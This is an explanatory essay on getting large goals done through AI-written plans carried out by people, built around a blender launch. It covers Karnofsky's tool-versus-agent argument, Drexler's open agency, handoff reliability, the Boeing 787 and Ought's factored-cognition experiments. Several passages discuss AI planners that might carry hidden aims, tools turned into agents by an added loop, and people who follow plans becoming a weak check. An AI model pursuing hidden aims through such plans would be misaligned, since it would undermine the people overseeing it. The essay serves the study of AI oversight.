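# Reaching real-world goals through AI-written plans that people carry out

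## What it means to reach a goal through documents that people carry out

An AI system can contribute to a large project by writing studies, designs, protocols and plans that people read and carry out, without acting in the world itself. Architects and management consultants have long worked in much this way. It is less clear whether a large project can be done this way from start to finish when an AI writes the documents, and whether people are safer when only they carry out the actions.

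A company launching a new kitchen blender could state its goal as a condition of the world: a year from now, the blender is on sale across the European Union, is safe and legal, and enough people buy it to cover its costs. The company could also state the project as a list of documents for someone to write.

| Document | What it contains | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Market study | What buyers own, what they pay, what they complain about | Managers choose a size, a motor and a price, and commit the money |
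| Drawings | Dimensions, materials, tolerances | Toolmakers cut the moulds and a factory builds the first units |
| Test protocol | The tests a sample must pass, with limits | Laboratory technicians run the tests on real machines |
| Safety file | Risk assessment, drawings, calculations, test results | The manufacturer declares that the product conforms, and inspectors may ask to see the file |
| Launch plan | Dates, stock, prices, advertising | Sales staff, warehouses and shops |

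In much of this paperwork, some documents can be written at a desk and others require physical tests. The test protocol starts from IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for kitchen machines, which covers appliances from blenders to can openers. BSI (2025), the British standards body, advises manufacturers to identify the standards that apply and pick out their testing criteria. An AI system could plausibly do this desk work. The test report also requires someone to run the machine on a bench and record measurements. TÜV Rheinland's *Test Report IEC 60335-2-14* (2022), for example, contains 132 pages on a 200-watt machine from the manufacturer Hurom.

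EU law also sets separate requirements for the paperwork and the product. *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), which covers electrical equipment, requires the manufacturer's technical file to include the results of design calculations and the test reports. The manufacturer must also ensure that the factory produces machines that comply. If production is careless, even a perfect file does not satisfy the directive or make a blender safe.

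An *outcome goal* is a goal stated as a condition of the world, such as "this blender is on sale and people are buying it". An *artifact task* is complete when someone delivers a specified item, such as a document, design or program. The *planner* is the person or system that produces the plans and other artifacts, here usually an AI system. An *executor* is a person or organisation that acts in the world on those artifacts, and a *handoff* is the point at which an artifact passes from its maker to whoever must use it. The roles can alternate. For example, the laboratory carries out the test protocol as an executor, but it also produces a test report, which goes back into the safety file.

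A reviewer can judge an artifact task by inspecting the artifact, for example by checking that the drawings are complete and the parts fit together on paper. The outcome goal depends on what happens after the handoffs, so inspecting the documents isn't enough to judge it. Even if all five documents are finished and competent, the launch can still fail because the moulds warp or a competitor cuts its price in the same month.

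### The tool and the agent

The best-known argument for keeping an AI system on the document side of the handoff comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He was explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections, as Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, put it, was that the institute took for granted that a very capable AI system would act on its own. He contrasted two sets of instructions. In slightly simplified form, a *tool* runs on these:

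1. Find the action that would do most to raise a chosen quantity, given the existing data.
2. Report that action to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other options that scored well.

An *agent* runs on these:

1. Find the action that would do most to raise a chosen quantity, given the existing data.
2. Carry out that action.

All the difficult thinking is in the step that the lists share. Karnofsky had sketched that step as a few lines of code a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer sympathetic to the institute. In the version that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed, the program turns the user's request into a scoring function $U$. It then goes through the possible actions $a$, predicts the outcome of each with a function $f$ that draws on a fixed data set $D$, and keeps the action with the highest score:

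$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

The last line of the code is a command to report $a^{*}$. Replacing it with a command to execute $a^{*}$ would make the program an agent. Karnofsky thought only $f$, the prediction function, would need to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that $f$ was the part that worried him.

Karnofsky's everyday example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, and the program does not steer the car. A tool asked to maximise the blender's first-year sales would print a launch plan with forecasts and some alternatives, while an agent would book the advertising and order the stock. Because the tool works from a fixed data set, if it lacks information, such as how hot the motor runs, it can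 only recommend that somebody measure it.

He hoped a tool would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent of the same ability. Users could inspect its reasoning and predictions. They would have no cause to suspect deliberate deception, he argued, because neither step of its instructions tells it to bring anything about. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but that would be an ordinary error, not deception. Researchers could also test a scoring function safely by reading what it recommended before anyone let a program act on it. He even expected such a tool to help with the institute's own problem of designing an agent whose aims people could live with. He thought tools ought to be the default picture of advanced AI, since practically all software of the time could run that way.

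He later lost much of this confidence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled once thinking that the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about AI risk, and said he had since changed his view. He gave his technical reasons in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thought that with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its answer. He did not rule out the tool approach, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

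The point about deep learning seriously weakens the original case. If nobody can inspect the calculation, the user can see only the reasoning that the system writes in its report. The expectation about defaults has also become less convincing, as *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, notes a recent surge of interest in AI agents. Critics had doubted the idea from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute classified such systems as "planning Oracles" in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, and the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be both more economically competitive and more intelligent.

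The division of labour survives. Karnofsky, though, was describing how a program works inside, with no aim driving it. A company that accepts only documents from an AI system ensures that its own people do the acting, but it still doesn't know whether the system has aims of its own.

The division also lasts only if people maintain it. Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed how easily someone could add a "master" program, a loop that keeps asking the tool for the best action and then performs it. Tallinn called such a program trivial, and Karnofsky granted that he was probably right. A system administrator, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, said he does this routinely. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. The blender company might do the same without much thought, connecting the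 planner's stock forecasts to its ordering system after a few good quarters, so that no person handles the step between them.

### Which parts of an agent stay with people

The two instruction lists differ in a single step, which makes the choice look all-or-nothing. A finer description comes from owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It starts from the observation that people tend to picture an AI agent as one indivisible thing, like a person, when the abilities that make up an agent can sit in different places. *Decomposing Agency* distinguishes four of them and illustrates each with someone making tea:

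- *Goals* are the things the agent is trying to achieve. She would like a cup of tea.
- *Implementation capacity* is the ability to act in the world. She has hands and legs.
- *Situational awareness* is an understanding of the world that bears on the goal. She knows where she is, where the kettle is and what making tea involves.
- *Planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that serve the goal in that situation. She decides to go downstairs and put the kettle on.

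The post treats planning capacity as a function that takes in a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would help. In principle, such a function doesn't need a goal of its own or any means of acting.

In the blender project, the toolmakers, technicians and sales staff hold all the implementation capacity. The company also sets the top-level goal of putting a blender on the market, but lower-level goals may not stay with people. A planner that receives one sentence about sales has to decide for itself how to trade a quieter motor against a lower price, and its choice stands unless a manager notices it in the drawings.

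Planning capacity moves to the AI system, but never all of it. According to the post, an employee who carries out a plan also brings some planning and awareness of their own. A toolmaker who sees that a wall of the jug is too thin to mould will usually call someone or thicken it. Each of the executors in the table will likewise plan a little, and the launch may depend on that planning.

This arrangement mainly divides situational awareness between the planner and the people who carry out the plan. *Decomposing Agency* describes two ways of taking advice that differ on this point. In one, the person who will act describes the situation, and the adviser works from the description. A chatbot is in this position because it has no independent view of the user's circumstances. In the other, the adviser already knows the situation or investigates it, as a doctor does by ordering tests before prescribing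 treatment for the patient to follow at home. An AI planner for the blender will fall somewhere between the two. It may well have more information than anyone in the company about safety standards and retail prices in thirty countries, but someone will have to tell it in writing that the factory's second moulding machine has been unreliable since spring.

The post is more cautious than Karnofsky was about motives. Planning without ulterior motives seems possible, since people can plan for goals they don't share, as when a homeowner works out how a burglar would get in. But the post allows that it may be hard to build a strong general planner without some goal-directed part getting in by accident, and the developers might also put one in on purpose. None of this is evidence about how well the split works in practice. About a year later, one of the post's writers commented that it asks far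 more questions than it answers and serves best as a background model. Eric Drexler, whose work inspired the post, had already proposed a fuller design called open agency, in which planning, choice, action and review are separate roles.

### Two questions

The first question is whether a chain of documents and handoffs reaches the goal. The blender plan succeeds only if the product is on the shelves and selling, within a time and at a cost the company can bear, however good the five documents are. The second question is whether leaving execution to people limits what the planner can bring about. Could the same AI system, acting directly, cause things that it cannot cause through people because they would notice, refuse, or fail to do them?

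Someone can consistently say yes to the chain and no to the limit, although Karnofsky hoped in 2012 for a yes to both. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that driving directions are probably harmless, but that big, complicated plans could lead to results people never intended if they follow them without knowing why. He also thought that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from such plans. On this view, the chain works because people trust the documents, and that same trust makes them a weak check on the planner. For example, a sales manager who follows a launch plan line by line because the last three plans worked is using very little independent judgment.

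Karnofsky had taken a related position in 2011, agreeing that a system that only reported its answers would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was worried about greedy or malicious users, who would have no wish to refuse a plan that served them.

The opposite pair of answers also makes sense. Someone may think that so much of a written plan gets lost on the way to the factory floor that the blender never ships. In that case, the planner cannot bring about much else through people either, good or bad. This limit comes from the weakness of the plans, so it would fade as the plans got better. Even now it might not prevent every harm, since some harms need fewer handoffs than a product launch does.

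The two answers are still connected, because both depend on how the people carrying out the plan behave. If the toolmaker, the laboratory and the sales manager each ask for reasons before they act, they are more likely to stop a bad plan, but the blender also reaches the shops later.

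## How a large goal is divided into roles and tasks

If the blender company asked one AI system for all five documents and followed whatever came back, a single opaque process would run the whole project. Drexler's design, called open agency, avoids this by separating the roles. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, meant it for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He thought one agent could handle narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car, efficiently and without much trouble.

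For the blender, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

1. Someone at the company writes the goal as a prompt. In Drexler's scheme a prompt can include a budget, a rough sketch and examples of earlier projects. The company might ask for a quiet blender that sells for under €60 within a year, and attach the drawings of its last kettle.
2. Several AI systems draft plans. One might propose a small motor and a low price, another a jug that also fits a machine the company already sells. The company will discard most of these drafts.
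3. Other AI systems criticise the plans. One looks for missing safety tests, another for sales forecasts that seem too hopeful. Drexler regards a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection.
4. Managers read the surviving plans with the criticisms attached, and choose one.
5. The managers break the chosen plan into tasks with budgets and deadlines. A toolmaker gets €80,000 and ten weeks to cut the moulds, and has no authority to spend more or to change the motor.
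6. Monitors who had no part in writing the plan compare the results with the forecasts.
7. The planners revise the plan in light of what the monitors found, and the managers choose again.

People keep the choice in step 4 because they lose little by deciding for themselves. Drexler (2019) had argued this earlier in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length technical report. He reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options to a company, and that even a manager in a hurry could glance down the list and pick one by instinct. He restricted the argument to large strategic decisions. He expected competition to push people into letting AI systems decide in missile defence or high-speed trading, where a fraction of a second matters.

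He also thought the planners shouldn't reduce each plan to a single score, because people often can't say exactly how much extra cost they would accept for a given reduction in risk. They can use the Pareto criterion instead, which removes a plan only if another plan is at least as good in every respect and better in one. A cheap, noisy blender and an expensive, quiet one would both stay on the list. The managers still depend on the AI systems for the forecasts, so if every plan understates the cost of the moulds, all five budgets will be wrong.

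### From services to roles

In 2019 Drexler called the idea *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that very general ability could come from many AI systems that each provide a limited service, including developing new services, without any one agent that does everything. Most of the systems he had in mind were specialised, as AI systems were at the time.

Drexler's main example was engineering design. One component talks with the customer, and another turns that conversation into a technical specification. A central program repeatedly proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. It can draw on a library of earlier designs, and experience with finished products is used in designing later ones. Drexler pointed out that human engineers already organise design in the same general way.

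Drexler treated medical research similarly. Writers on AI safety had worried about telling a single superintelligent system to cure cancer, since nothing in that order forbids stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler listed the many parties who take part in biomedical research. Some develop techniques and run experiments, while others allocate money, review competing proposals, treat patients or write regulations. None of them has to act on an order as broad as "cure cancer", and an AI system that took over one of these jobs wouldn't either.

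The later proposal keeps this division of labour but puts much less emphasis on specialised systems. By then large language models could draft a plan, criticise it and summarise the results, depending on the prompt. Drexler wrote that open agency "describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill those roles", so a highly capable model could fill any or all of them. He also allows AI systems to carry out the tasks in step 5. A company that leaves all physical work and spending to people is using a restricted version of his scheme.

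Drexler's recent synthesis of two years of essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares the arrangement to the way institutions carry out very ambitious projects. Planning teams develop alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, operational units perform limited tasks, and monitoring identifies problems. People have landed spacecraft on the Moon this way, although no single person understood the whole project. In Drexler's account, results can change the goal as well as the plan. For example, the blender company might learn from its first buyers that it should have been making soup machines.

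An essay in the same series, *The Platform*, divides any large undertaking into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. Drexler notes that writing a plan is a "bounded, episodic task" even if the plan would span decades, because the planner finishes it and someone then compares it with the alternatives. So planning can remain an artifact task however large the outcome goal is. The other four stages still have to happen, and they overlap. Adapting a product can mean returning to design.

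The comparison with institutions is decent evidence that people can reach large goals by dividing them up. It is weaker evidence that written handoffs alone are enough, since the people who sent spacecraft to the Moon could also ask each other questions in person.

### When tasks come apart cleanly

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, explained why dividing a project can help so much. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the subassembly he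 is putting together.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. The chance of finishing without an interruption is then, for Tempus's whole watch and for one of Hora's subassemblies:

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

Tempus finishes about 43 watches in a million attempts. Hora completes nine in ten of the assemblies he starts, but each watch requires 111 of them: a hundred small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the final assembly. He loses about five parts' worth of work to each interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. Simon combined these figures and estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. That estimate undercounts the time Hora spends on the assemblies he finishes. In a full count, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora adds 1,170, so the ratio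 is closer to 2,000.

Simon mainly wanted to explain how complicated organisms could evolve, and he warned against taking the number seriously for that purpose. His general point also applies to the blender project, where a stable subassembly is a document that stays valid when something else goes wrong. If a competitor cuts its price, the company has to rewrite the launch plan but can keep the drawings and the safety file. If the motor supplier goes bankrupt, the company may have to discard the drawings, the test results and much of the safety file.

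Hora's advantage depends on finding a way to design the watch in pieces. Simon called systems that allow this *nearly decomposable*, meaning that the links within each part are strong and the links between parts are weak but not zero. He illustrated the idea with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature differs from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

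One can write this as a table of numbers $r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small value $\varepsilon$. Over a short time, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long time, the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

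In a project, an *interface* is the agreed information that lets people work on two parts separately and still have them fit together. The person designing the packaging for a blender needs its outer dimensions, its weight and perhaps how far it can fall before the jug cracks, but she doesn't need to know how the motor works. The designer of the housing is in a much harder position, because he needs to know where the motor gets hot, how it vibrates and whether the electrical engineer is likely to change it next week.

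Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature and in organisations, where departmental boundaries act much like the walls between rooms. But he added that if some important systems lack this structure, people may largely fail to notice or understand them, because there would be too many interactions to keep track of. The projects that come to mind as examples of successful division may therefore overstate how easily projects can be divided.

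### Sorting the blender tasks

In his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, the organisation theorist James Thompson described three ways an organisation's units can depend on each other. They differ in the direction work flows, which Simon's distinction between weak and strong links leaves out. Under *pooled* interdependence, units contribute to the same whole but pass no work to each other. Under *sequential* interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. Under *reciprocal* interdependence, work passes back and forth, so each unit has to respond to what the other has just done. Thompson matched each with a method of coordination: standard rules for pooled work, a plan for sequential work, and mutual adjustment for reciprocal work.

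The tasks in the blender launch could fall out as follows.

| Tasks | How they affect each other | Interdependence | What coordinates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User manuals for different countries | A delay in Portugal doesn't hold up Finland | Pooled | One template and one list of required warnings |
| Drawings, moulds, first units, bench tests, declaration of conformity | Each needs the one before it | Sequential | A schedule and a specification for each delivery |
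| Motor, blades, jug and housing | A stronger motor runs hotter, needs bigger vents and makes more noise | Reciprocal | Designers who talk often and change their own parts |
| Retail price, expected sales and factory cost | Price affects sales, sales affect the cost per unit, and cost affects the price | Reciprocal | Managers, the factory and sales staff settling the figures together |

Documents work well for the tasks in the first two rows. A translator can work from a template without meeting the other translators, and a laboratory can start from a protocol and a box of samples. The tasks in the last two rows are harder to coordinate this way, because any document about the motor goes out of date as soon as somebody moves a vent. Thompson expected sensible organisations to put people with reciprocal tasks together in one small group before arranging the sequential tasks.

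An AI planner could take over some of this mutual adjustment. If one system designs the motor mounting, blades, jug and housing together, it can try thousands of combinations before it hands anything to a person, and the four tasks become a single artifact task. This may be one of the biggest advantages of a capable planner. It works less well when the design must also be adjusted to physical conditions. The jug's shape, for example, depends on how the plastic flows in the factory's moulds, which the planner will learn only when someone makes a jug.

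The tasks in the sequential row also stay sequential only while things go well. Suppose the handle comes loose in the laboratory's drop test. The designers change the drawing, the toolmaker alters a mould, and the laboratory asks for new samples. For a few weeks, people repeat earlier steps instead of moving on to the declaration. Anyone planning the project from the schedule alone would underestimate how often the same people have to speak to each other.

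### What a chain of handoffs does to reliability

Even a project that splits well can fail through the sheer number of its handoffs. Suppose the blender launch needs 20, and each has a 95% chance of going right, meaning that the document is correct and the executor uses it as intended. If all 20 have to go right and their errors are independent, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

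Each handoff taken alone looks quite safe, but the project fails almost two times in three. Now suppose a check at every handoff catches four errors in five, and the company corrects whatever it catches. The chance that an error gets through falls from 5% to 1%, and

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the handoffs of a blender launch, but they show why the placement of checks matters. A company that tests only the finished product has to start over after a failure, much as Tempus did. Even with a perfect final test, it would go through all 20 steps nearly three times on average before a product passed, or about 56 steps in total. If perfect checks after each step let it redo only the step that failed, it would need about 21 steps.

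The calculation assumes that errors in different handoffs are independent. In practice, one mistake often causes several. If the market study has the wrong voltage for the countries where the blender will sell, the mistake passes into the drawings, the test protocol and the launch plan. For a given error rate at each handoff, this clustering can make the project more likely to succeed. In the extreme case, where either all 20 handoffs fail together or none do, the project succeeds 95% of the time. The same number of errors falls on fewer projects, though each of those projects has many more of them.

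Shared mistakes between the planner and the checker are much more damaging. Suppose half of the planner's errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker has too. The checker catches none of those, and still catches four in five of the rest. Now 3% of handoffs contain an uncaught error instead of 1%, and the chance of success drops from 82% to

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

Drexler's account of open agency relies on diverse, independent critics and monitors, which is in some tension with his claim that one highly capable model could fill every role. If the company uses the same model to write and review the safety file, a gap in the model's knowledge of food-contact plastics could affect both the file and the review. Different instructions may make the review more thorough, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned. A bench test is a better check here because whether the plastic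 cracks or leaches doesn't depend on what the model knows.

The arithmetic overstates the harm from uncaught errors by treating every one as fatal, when an experienced toolmaker will often repair a faulty drawing without mentioning it. It also overstates the benefit of checks by assuming they never do harm. Reviewers sometimes reject good work or "correct" it into something worse, and each review takes time.

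### Chip foundries and the Boeing 787

Chip manufacturing is probably the best example of people building something extremely complicated from a file. Many companies that design chips don't own a factory. They send a layout file to a *foundry*, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, and get back finished silicon wafers. The file describes the shapes on each layer of the chip, sometimes billions of them.

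This works because the foundry issues design rules in advance, such as how narrow a wire may be and how much space it needs on each side. The foundry also supplies models of how its transistors behave, so designers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it. A program then checks the layout against the rules and lists every violation. The designers can therefore do their work without knowing how the factory etches a wire, and the foundry doesn't need to know what the chip is for.

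The split between chip design and manufacturing became common only after people had worked to make it possible. In the 1970s, chip designers usually worked at the company that ran the factory and learned its peculiarities from colleagues. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway, whose textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* appeared in 1980, taught students a simplified set of rules that ignored most of those peculiarities. The rules wasted some space on the chip, but they let people design for a factory they had never seen.

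The foundry promises only to make what is in the file. A layout can obey every rule and still add two numbers wrongly, and the designers have to catch such errors in their own simulations. Design and manufacturing are also less separate for the newest processes, where the rules are still changing and the foundry's engineers work closely with its largest customers. So even here, the handoff works best when the foundry already understands the process well.

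Boeing's 787 airliner shows how a division of work can go wrong. On earlier aircraft, Boeing had done more of the detailed design itself and had suppliers build parts to its drawings. For the 787, which it launched in 2004, it made suppliers in several countries responsible for designing as well as building large sections. Those suppliers passed some of the work to their own suppliers. Boeing planned for the sections to reach its factory near Seattle almost complete, so that its workers could join them within days.

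The first sections arrived with parts and wiring missing, and Boeing's workers had to finish jobs that the plan had assigned to other companies. In 2009 tests showed that the joint between the wings and the body needed strengthening. Different companies had made the two sides of that joint, and Boeing postponed the first flight while engineers designed a repair. The same year, Boeing bought the South Carolina factory of Vought, the supplier that made rear sections of the fuselage. Boeing delivered the first aircraft to an airline in September 2011, more than three years late.

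Outsourced design was one of several causes of the 787's delay. The plane was the first large airliner with a body and wings made mostly of carbon-fibre composite, its schedule was very ambitious, and a strike stopped production for about eight weeks in 2008. It might well have been late even if one company had done all the design work in one building.

Handoffs were harder for Boeing's suppliers than for the foundry's customers, who work to rules that engineers have tested over many earlier chips. The suppliers were designing neighbouring parts of a new kind of structure at the same time, so the information they needed from each other kept changing. Boeing divided the work between companies by visible section of the aircraft, but the load on a wing passes through the joint into the body. The work was reciprocal in Thompson's sense, and Boeing had planned it too much as if it were sequential.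 The blender company would face the same risk on a smaller scale if it hired separate firms for the motor and the housing before anyone knew how hot the motor would get.

### Ngo's objection

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that many complex tasks don't break into separable subtasks as easily as Drexler's scheme requires. His example was writing the post itself, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. That impression came from conversations, essays and broad background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post, or what the first could pass to the second.

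Ngo objected to requiring people to specify, or even understand, the parts of intelligence and how they connect, though he didn't deny that intelligence has parts. He thought machine learning had already shown that systems trained on a whole task tend to outperform systems people assemble from separate steps, because people don't know what the best internal structure is. He also suspected that many services would need similar abilities, which would make merging the services more efficient.

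He also worried that combining many limited services to handle an unfamiliar task would be difficult in itself, and that whatever combined them would need a broad understanding of the world. Boeing had that job on the 787. It had outsourced much of the detailed design but still needed to know a great deal about that design to see which sections were in trouble.

Drexler's best reply is in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Ngo had mostly read and which argues that "information flow and knowledge naturally cluster in real-world task structures". A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Merging the daily work of these fields would bring little benefit even if one mind could hold them all, because a chemist seldom needs to know which customer is late in paying. The manager who coordinates the specialists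 needs only some of what each one knows. If a company gave the whole job to one opaque system, that system would still have to do the chemistry and the accounts, but nobody could see how the work was divided.

This answers Ngo better for a chemical plant than for an essay, because organisations already do the things in Drexler's examples, while a single person can write an essay. But in open agency any role can go to a highly capable model, so the essay doesn't have to be split. One model can write all of it as a single artifact task, with other systems criticising the draft and a person deciding whether to publish it. Experiments can partly answer how small the pieces can get before the thinking suffers, and researchers have run some in which each person gets only a fragment of a problem.

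When a large task is left whole, other people see only the finished document and can't check the work along the way. Ngo described a trade-off in which making each service less powerful makes it easier to ensure that it is safe, but harder to combine the services into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

The disagreement is about why human work is divided the way it is. Drexler thinks the divisions come mostly from the tasks, in which case a very capable planner would benefit from them too. If they instead exist mostly because people learn slowly and can hold only so much in mind, such a planner would do better to ignore them. The history of the chip industry suggests that both explanations are partly true, since Mead and Conway made the boundary between design and fabrication cleaner and accepted slightly worse chips in return.

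When people carry out the plans, some of the divisions have to stay, no matter what the planner could achieve without them. The planner can organise its own design work in ways that nobody understands, but the toolmaker still needs a drawing he can read and the laboratory still needs a protocol. Ngo's objection to interfaces that people can understand therefore applies fully at every handoff to a person. There may be a better design for the jug that nobody could explain in a drawing, and this company could not use it.

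## Experiments on splitting thinking into separate pieces

*Factored cognition* means solving a thinking task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees only that piece. It is based on the guess that complex thinking splits cleanly, which Ngo doubted. Ought, a non-profit research group, ran most of the experiments with people between 2018 and 2020.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a branch of physics she has never studied, and she will probably fail. She could do a lot more with 100 assistants who are as able and motivated as she is and are also limited to 15 minutes of thinking, but who work so fast that she gets every answer immediately. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on down, the group might be able to answer almost any question, or there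 might be some questions it can't answer however many assistants it has.

The hypothesis is that almost any problem can be solved by splitting the thinking into separate pieces. Ought cared about this because people can record their thinking in small steps, and AI systems can learn to imitate those steps. A company could then get a launch plan for its blender along with every small question and answer behind it, and a manager could check any of them.

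### One question as a tree

One of Ought's test questions was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimetre long. Ought split it into the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. With one more level and some rough guesses for the figures, the tree looks like this:

- How many cells are in the frog? (Divide the first volume by the second: about 25 million.)
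  - What is the volume of the frog? (Treat it as an ellipsoid: about 50 mm³.)
    - How long is it? (8 mm)
    - How wide and how tall is its body? (4 mm and 3 mm)
  - What is the volume of one of its cells? (About 2,000 cubic micrometres.)

The person who looks up the frog's length doesn't need to know that anyone is counting cells. But amphibian cells tend to be larger than human ones, so if the last question refers only to "a cell", the worker may give a human figure and make the final answer wrong. Whoever writes a sub-question has to guess what the person answering it will need to know.

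### Passing a puzzle along in ten-minute turns

In late 2018 Ought tested a chain of workers instead of a tree. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a working program. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before a new one took over. Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, solving four of them in about 47 hours of total work.

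A player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. Fifteen of the 40 had fewer than five attempts, so many of the failures are unfinished work. The longest chain, which had 41 players, is more informative. A mistake in one line of code was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes.

Ought offered several explanations. Players tended to try to make progress themselves when preparing the work for the next person would have helped more, and they took a few turns to learn this. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so splitting the work may not have been the cause. Players also couldn't be sure that strangers earlier in the chain had left the code working. One player remembered opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear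 next step that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Such a step has weak links to the rest of the work, like the parts Simon described.

Around the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with an app called Mosaic, in which seven to ten participants split questions into trees of smaller pieces. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, a US college admission test, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought thought participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It also suspected that the time limits had made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write.

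### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers that experts had written. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If experts can already answer a question well, nobody needs to rebuild the answer from fragments. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. And splitting up the production of anything interesting had required enormous trees. The blender company's managers similarly have to judge a safety file they could not have written.

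In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read no more than 650 characters, far too few to cover the whole review. Two experts had read all of it, and each offered an answer, but one of them was trying to trick the judge. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions, and each one started a new round in which another judge, with the same limit, chose between two expert answers.

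Ought could not show that this worked reliably. It had hoped that players would develop good ways of questioning the experts by trying to win, but many of their tactics suited only this game and this kind of review. A careless mistake could let the dishonest expert win, so Ought planned to give each piece to several people and have them vote. The trees still grew very large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question.

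Ought's last major experiment was simpler. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations, even if the claim was false. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did.

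Ought built 51 arguments, and 49 of them received enough judgments at every step. These are the results with the settings that Ought found best for each version:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a two-level argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

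The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who rejected everything would get 51% and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. When Ought took the median judgment of each step and required at least 75% confidence, accuracy on the two-level arguments fell to 55%. The data don't show that two levels worked better than one, although some judges of the two-level arguments had more text to read. Ought's own staff had also picked claims that suited short arguments, so a typical claim would probably be harder to judge.

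When judges accepted a false claim, they had usually failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the people in it "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The clues to this meaning were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200. In other cases, judges rejected a true claim because the evidence for it was indirect. A reviewer can make it obvious over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any single sentence.

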